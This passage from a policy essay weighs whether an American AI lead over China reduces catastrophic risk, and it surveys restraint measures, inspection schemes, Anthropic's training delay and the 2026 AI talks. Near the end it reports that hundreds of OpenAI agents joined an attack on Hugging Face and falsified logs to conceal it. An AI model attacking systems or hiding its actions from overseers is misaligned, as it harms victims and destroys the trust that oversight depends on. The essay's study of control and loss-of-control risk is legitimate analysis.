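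Wanting a lead is consistent with wanting to use it for safety. But China would have to accept the lead first and then trust the United States to use it well, which is the commitment problem again. Amodei's earlier writing makes that trust harder. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Amodei wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". A Chinese planner who has read both essays can't easily tell whether the United States would use an extra year to test its models or to build weapons.

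Anthropic argues that China is most likely to cooperate on safety when the American lead is large. The country that is behind has reason to want a slowdown, because it would gain time to catch up, but that gives the leader less reason to offer one. Daniel Remler doubts that China is interested in negotiating from behind, which also counts against Anthropic's view. Neither side has much evidence, because the United States has never had the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for.

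### How the size of a lead affects each catastrophic move

| | Parity | Small lead (a few months) | Large lead (a year or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader disarms or dominates its rivals | Least likely, unless one side suddenly pulls away | Unlikely while rivals have time to adapt | Most likely, though nuclear retaliation may still prevent it |
| A state attacks its rival's AI programme | Less likely if both expect parity to last | More likely if the laggard expects the gap to grow or the leader expects to lose its lead | Most likely if the laggard expects to be dominated |
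| A state releases AI that nobody can control | Likely if the rivals mistrust each other | Likely, because the leader has little time to spare | Least likely, if the leader uses its time for safety |

The best size of lead depends on which of these dangers is greatest. Suppose a small lead carries a 20 per cent chance of losing control of AI and a 2 per cent chance of a major war. A large lead that halved the chance of losing control would reduce the total danger as long as the chance of war stayed below about 13 per cent. But if the leader used its extra time mostly to get further ahead, and the chance of losing control fell only to 18 per cent, the large lead would be more dangerous once the chance of war exceeded about 4 per cent.

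### Would a leader spend its lead on safety?

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, is one piece of evidence that a clear lead is safer. In April 2026 the company gave the model only to selected partners so that they could repair their products. In one month, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security faults than in all of 2025. A company with a rival a few days behind would have found it harder to hold back such a model. But Anthropic delayed only the wider release, and *2028* cites Mythos Preview as a reason for the United States to move faster, calling 2026 a potential "breakaway opportunity" for American AI.

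Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. In its safety policy, Anthropic promises a delay under certain conditions if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, but no one can yet tell whether it would keep that promise.

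The record of governments is less encouraging. In September 2026 American leaders refused to give up any of their lead, and Qian found nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead would be enough. The atomic bomb project also did not become more careful once Germany was clearly losing. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Officials who think this way would want to protect a larger lead.

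Anthropic's *2028* describes an ongoing contest with no finish line, which makes it hard to say when a country should use up its lead on safety. If a lead is always useful, there will always be a reason to save it for later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the dangers of AI can appear at many stages, including long after the first AGI, so a country that used up its lead on making the first system safe would have none left for the next.

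A lead also gives a country only a little time to slow down. If the United States were 12 months ahead and worked at half speed for a year while China kept its pace, its lead would fall to six months. Amodei wants an extra year or two, and getting it from the lead alone would use up all of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small requires many years of slower progress. If that is right, no plausible American lead would be long enough.

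Finally, a company's lead over its domestic rivals may be much shorter than its country's lead. If Anthropic were eight months ahead of every Chinese developer but two weeks ahead of OpenAI, it could pause for only two weeks before OpenAI overtook it. American companies could use the full eight months only if they slowed down together. Amodei therefore proposes that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, but some agreements would face legal obstacles that the companies would need the government's help to overcome.

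## How rivals could restrain themselves, alone and by agreement

A state can hold back on its own or agree with its rival that both will. Acting alone is quicker because nobody has to negotiate, but it reassures a rival only if the rival notices and believes it. An agreement can bind both sides if each can check what the other is doing.

A state can restrain itself without slowing its AI development, by limiting what it will do with the results. Most proposals for acting alone take this form.

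### Promising not to use a lead

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. The United States would keep its lead and give up only the option of crushing other states, in return for a lower risk that one of them attacks first. There is some precedent in the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance with Moscow stable, even though this made it less able to win a nuclear war.

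The promise need not be completely convincing. China would fear for its survival only if it thought that a decisive advantage was possible, that the United States would gain one, and that Washington would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. Suppose China puts these chances at 50, 60 and 80 per cent, for an overall danger of 24 per cent, and would attack if the danger were above 15 per cent. Washington would then only have to lower the last chance from 80 to 50 per cent. If China were already certain that the United States would gain the advantage, Washington would have to lower it to 15 per cent.

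Even so, the commitment problem makes any such promise hard to believe. A government's good behaviour today is weak evidence of what it would do once no other country could stop it, and its leaders may change their minds when domination becomes possible.

States often back up their promises by spending money or making some other sacrifice, but this works badly when the promise is not to dominate a rival. Suppose avoiding a Chinese attack is worth 10 to an American government that means to leave China alone, and 50 to one that means to dominate it. Either government would give up 5 for a gesture that calmed Beijing, but only the aggressive one would give up 30. A sacrifice therefore wouldn't show Beijing that the American government was peaceful, and a large one might suggest the opposite.

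A penalty for breaking the promise works better. In this example, the aggressive government gains 40 by dominating China instead of leaving it alone, so a penalty above 40 would stop it, and the peaceful government would never incur the penalty. But it is hard to find anyone to impose it. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little leverage over a state that could dominate them.

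### What Washington could do now

Patell and Guest suggest several measures that would not need new technology:

| Measure | Why a rival might believe it | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks between officials | Repeated contact gives evidence of American aims, and of any change in them | Officials can make promises at no cost |
| Telling AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty, in the document that sets out how they should behave | The rule is public, and removing it could cause a scandal | Anyone with full access to a model can retrain it cheaply |
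| Appointing officials with a long record of restraint | A career is hard to fake | Their successors may be different |
| Making the president consult Congress before a first strike | Congress would have a chance to object | It would limit the president's freedom to act quickly |
| Letting more of Congress oversee secret AI weapons | More people could raise the alarm | The new rules might convince rivals that such weapons are close |

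The wording of a law on first strikes would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill, which never passed, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and last only an afternoon. Existing law also lets a president tell only a few congressional leaders about a covert operation, or tell Congress afterwards.

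None of these measures would be enough alone, but Patell and Guest think several together might be. If each of the five made Washington a tenth less likely to abuse its power, the chance of abuse would fall from 80 per cent in the example above to 47 per cent, and the overall danger to 14 per cent, just below the point at which China would attack. This assumes the measures work independently. But most of them depend on a president who obeys the law and cares about public opinion, and a president who didn't could ignore them all.

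The promises would also have to cover private companies. Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power, so a pledge that bound only the Pentagon might not reassure them.

### Deposits and self-limiting weapons

Patell and Guest also describe stronger guarantees, which they consider speculative and far outside what Washington would accept today. The United States could deposit something valuable with a third party and forfeit the deposit if it attacked. Money is a poor choice, because AI could make the country so rich that it no longer cared about the loss. A deposit worth 3 per cent of American output would be worth only 0.3 per cent of output if the economy grew tenfold.

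AI chips might be a better deposit. The United States could keep many of them in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. An aggressive United States might try to recapture the chips, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival. The current administration is moving in the opposite direction. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump said in November he would penalise American companies that tried to build data centres abroad.

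Another idea is the "active shield", a weapon with built-in limits that let it fire only in response to an attack. A rival would have to be sure that the limits worked and that the United States had no weapons without them. The most drastic idea is a mechanism that would automatically destroy or lock important American assets if it detected an American first strike. This would not depend on anyone's willingness to punish the United States, but a false alarm could be ruinous, and it's hard to imagine a president agreeing to such a mechanism.

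The United States could also try to build AI that cannot be used to dominate other countries. Researchers can't yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and an AI that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons. It might also help to build a successor without the same limits. A developer could try to make each generation pass the limits on to the next, but that would mean building AI whose goals people cannot easily change, even if it went wrong. A measure meant to reassure China could therefore increase the risk of losing control of the AI.

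### Rewarding a rival for not attacking

A state that is falling behind compares attacking with the future it expects if it keeps the peace. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, discusses improving that future, an approach he calls "reassure and reward". American and Chinese companies could develop some AI together or exchange technology. The United States could be more open about its projects, or deliberately leave its data centres exposed to attack, as MAIM's supporters recommend. Even a joint project with American allies that excluded China might reassure Beijing, if Beijing expected the allies to restrain Washington.

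A rival has most reason to trust a reward that arrives steadily and stops if either side misbehaves. After a single large reward, the rival has nothing to lose by misbehaving. But a steady reward can fail too, because the stronger state may stop providing it once it no longer fears an attack.

The reward also has to be something the rival wants. American chips are an obvious candidate, but China may not want many of them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it could buy under licence, while it tried to build its own supply. If China expects Washington to cut off any supply it depends on, it has good reason to avoid relying on American chips.

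Rewards can also make an attack easier. Shared technology might improve China's ability to launch cyberattacks, and openness would help it choose targets. Leaving data centres exposed could reassure China only if China believed it could do enough damage to deter the United States, but the American AI industry may be too large and spread out for that. Private companies own most of the industry and would be unlikely to agree to make their property easier to destroy.

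Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that a suspicious government will notice whatever fits its suspicions. Racing hard makes reassurance more difficult, but a few restrained acts won't undo years of hostility. He therefore thinks the approach may work better with other countries than between the United States and China, at least for now.

### Becoming harder to hurt

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would each formally pledge not to attack the other's AI programme. They could also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also protect itself by spying more closely on foreign AI projects, continuing to invest so that it did not fall far behind, and making its AI industry and the rest of society more resilient.

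Mazarr admits that the United States and China trust each other too little for the pledges to be enough. A rival would have more reason to believe in defenses than in pledges. If the United States spread its computing across many defended sites and could keep its power and water running after a cyberattack, China could see that a first strike would accomplish little. Mazarr compares this to second-strike capability in the nuclear stand-off.

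It would be expensive, though, because the country would have to protect infrastructure and train the public for emergencies as well as spread out its computing. Mueller adds that a state must pay for most protection in advance.

Mazarr's main premise is that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. Scientists would have to test an AI's discoveries and factories would have to make its inventions, so no single moment would give one country absolute power. Military hardware is slow to build, which supports this view. But if Mazarr is wrong and a lead of a few months is decisive, a state that kept its pledge would give up its last chance to avoid defeat, so states would be most tempted to break the pledge when they most needed it.

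The pledge would also conflict with some current American thinking, since CNAS has urged Washington to study how to keep China from reaching AGI. An American promise not to attack would be more believable if officials openly rejected that option.

Frelinger and Mueller rely less on promises. Under their "AGI Rideout" strategy, published in April 2026, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter the new weapons that AI might give its adversaries. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whoever reaches AGI first, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It does not aim to win the race or to slow it.

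A considerable strength of this approach is that a rival wouldn't have to trust American intentions for it to work. It also makes losing less frightening, since a country that could live safely in second place would have less reason to race. But the rival may still wonder what the United States would do once its defences protected it, and weapons that counter Chinese forces may also be useful for attacking China.

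### When one company slows down

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

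Anthropic's six-week delay in training sets it back against its competitors, but will probably slow AI as a whole very little. In December, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the six weeks. The estimate is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and other companies have not promised to wait.

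The delay may still be useful if the company spends the six weeks on work it would otherwise have skipped. It could also make it easier for another company to do the same.

The announcement does less to reassure China. Chinese officials can't easily confirm that the training run hasn't started, and the United States gives up no lead if OpenAI or Google moves ahead in the meantime. The announcement does show that people who have seen unreleased American models think some danger is serious enough to justify a commercial sacrifice, which is useful information in a trust dilemma. But China needs to know whether the American government is worried, and in September it rejected Amodei's call for a slower pace.

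### What inspectors could check

Rivals could slow down together if each could detect cheating. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explain why cheating is unusually hard to detect with AI. How easily inspectors can monitor a technology depends on whether its military and civilian versions look different, and whether it is confined to a few places or spread throughout the economy and armed forces.

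Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" where inspections would expose too many secrets. Outsiders can count warships without going aboard, because warships look different from merchant ships. Nuclear power shares equipment with nuclear weapons, but inspectors can visit a reactor without learning much about a country's tanks or its other industries. AI has neither advantage, and Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would not work for general-purpose models.

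Their argument is strongest against an agreement that bans military AI and allows civilian AI. A limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model would apply to both, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Such a limit would also hold back harmless projects, which is a high price, but it would let inspectors concentrate on large physical objects:

| What to check | How | What inspectors could miss |
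|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records and counts at data centres | Smuggled chips, and what the chips are doing |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power supply and cooling equipment | Small or hidden sites |
| Training | Chips with built-in limits on their use | Older chips without the limits |
| Finished models | Tests of what they can do and will refuse to do | Secret models, and changes made after the test |

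Chips with built-in limits, or "hardware-enabled guarantees", would be the most useful of these, because they could enforce a rule without an inspector seeing the code. But Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop. If the current trend continued for three years, the length of tasks AI can complete would double ten times, and the agreement might come too late.

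Inspectors would have to count chips very accurately. Suppose one country has 5 million AI chips and the other has 500,000, and inspectors can account for 98 per cent in each. That would leave 100,000 chips unaccounted for in the first country and 10,000 in the second. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has fewer than 100,000 chips. The same margin of error gives the country with more chips a better opportunity to cheat. At present that country is the United States, so China has good reason to demand strict inspections, even though it is the more secretive country.

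The limit would also need regular revision. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a fixed limit would allow a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power when the limit was set. The two governments would have to keep renegotiating it as the technology changed, and each new limit could cause a dispute.

Imperfect verification can still help. Katzke and Futerman's example shows that a state may hold back once inspections make a rival's secret cheating less dangerous than the state's own project. A chip count that could detect a very large training run might meet that standard for a while, even if it missed smaller ones.

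### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe propose to get around the dead zone by deliberately making military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. They think a cartel of the leading states and AI companies could set the rules. Military systems might carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or be developed on isolated networks. They might also have to explain their decisions in a way humans can follow. Inspectors could then recognise military systems more easily, and rivals could negotiate limits on the most dangerous ones.

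Governments have created such differences before, usually for other reasons. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, outsiders could easily tell them apart, because both countries had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them and kept liquid-fuelled space rockets above ground to carry heavy loads.

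Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States could impose rules by itself, because DeepSeek produced competitive models despite American export controls. They also think an agreement between Washington and Beijing would be too narrow, since other governments and private companies will shape how people use AI. A cartel could refuse to share military AI with countries that ignored its rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports, similarly kept sensitive technology from India until the group granted the country an exemption in 2008.

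AI companies might join an agreement for commercial reasons. Wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council sells at a higher price, and some large retailers won't buy uncertified wood. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments could also help AI companies pay for compliance. However, competing AI companies that coordinate their plans may violate antitrust law.

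The plan's obvious weakness is that a state can cheat by leaving the watermark off a military system and claiming the system is civilian. Inspectors would then have to examine supposedly civilian systems, which puts them back in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe expect the rules to make cheating slower and more expensive, as inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made Iran's nuclear work harder to hide. That would help, but Iran still hid parts of its work for years.

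They also acknowledge that the cartel could work only if secret advantages were brief and cheating brought little benefit. They assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at nearly the same time and that companies will make most breakthroughs public. In 2026, however, companies keep their newest models to themselves for a time, and outsiders know little about how fast AI is speeding up research. If a secret breakthrough could be decisive, the incentive to cheat would be too strong for the cartel to hold.

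Even a successful cartel would deal mainly with weapons. A company could lose control of a civilian model while following every rule about military ones, so the cartel would need separate rules for safety tests or the pace of development.

### The talks of 2026

The United States and China are far from agreeing to inspections, but their leaders discussed AI at three summits in 2026. The first was in May, when Trump visited Beijing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a shared aim of "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a broad phrase that committed neither government to any limit on AI. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *What Trump and Xi achieved in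 Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' views from Stanford's DigiChina project, described the promise of the new channels as "uncertain".

News of the planned AI talks came out in July. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators took the talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the race. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world.

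Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes what the two governments published after the summit. They agreed to:

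- hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November
- set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American version. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, the administration's preferred name for AI of every kind, so the title "Super Intelligence Dialogue" does not limit the talks to superintelligence. The Chinese Foreign Ministry used "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In its account, China added that AI must remain under human control, a principle the two countries had already accepted for nuclear weapons in 2024.

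Lonergan notes that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification and don't limit either country's AI development. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals easier to understand and accidents less likely to escalate. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was still reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

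Before the third summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Trump announced that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ reported that the administration had given no details about what the guardrails would cover or when the two countries would negotiate them.

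The two November announcements are less firm than the September agreements, which both governments put in writing. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, in China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi spoke more generally of working together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of "major" military actions or operations. The difference matters because a flash war could begin with a minor action.

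### How an incident channel might work

The channel could be useful even if the broader talks achieve little. Nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and they falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. If American agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning from Washington could prevent retaliation.

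Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two countries would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Technical staff could handle most cases, but Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach the two leaders.

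Governments would not always believe a warning at first, since a rival that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could also call it an accident. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who supports a hotline but says it is unclear how either side would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A government could make its explanation more convincing by sharing technical records and shutting the agents down. But the records might reveal how the company's AI works, so officials might hesitate to share them. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects such information.

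If each government used the channel to report ten minor accidents honestly, the other would have some reason to believe its report of a serious one. This would take time, and companies would have to admit mistakes they might prefer to keep quiet.

### Did racing pressure produce this restraint?

The race helped create the need for an incident channel, because fast development makes accidents more likely and rivalry makes them easier to mistake for attacks. But it has also kept the talks from covering anything that would slow either country's AI development. On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in other countries. After the meeting, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

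Neither a hotline nor an exchange of testing methods reduces the number of chips a company can use or delays a training run. The rule on military decisions could slow some action on the battlefield, but it doesn't affect the race to build better models. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. McGuire also said that China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Such competition complicates any talks on cooperation.

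The rivalry was just as intense in November as in September, so it does not explain Trump's change of tone. KJZZ links the timing to growing technology outages in the United States, which had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. Voters had also just shown their opposition to new data centres in the midterm elections. "Problem is, it may be too super," Trump said of the technology. His change of tone is slight evidence against Tan's prediction that states would not change their behaviour even after a serious warning, although so far Trump's statements have changed more than his government's actions.

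Experts also disagree about how the American lead affects the talks. Kyle Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the lead makes him more willing to approve them. The Chinese commentators who saw the talks as a sign of American fear would expect that confidence to make him less willing. A Chinese model that clearly matched the best American ones would help settle the matter, because Trump would lose interest in joint guardrails if Chan is right and want them more if the commentators are.

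Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they define what counts as an AI incident and decide who will answer the call, the channel will be much closer to working. An agreement not to release models that fail a common safety test would be the first time both countries had accepted a limit that could slow them down.
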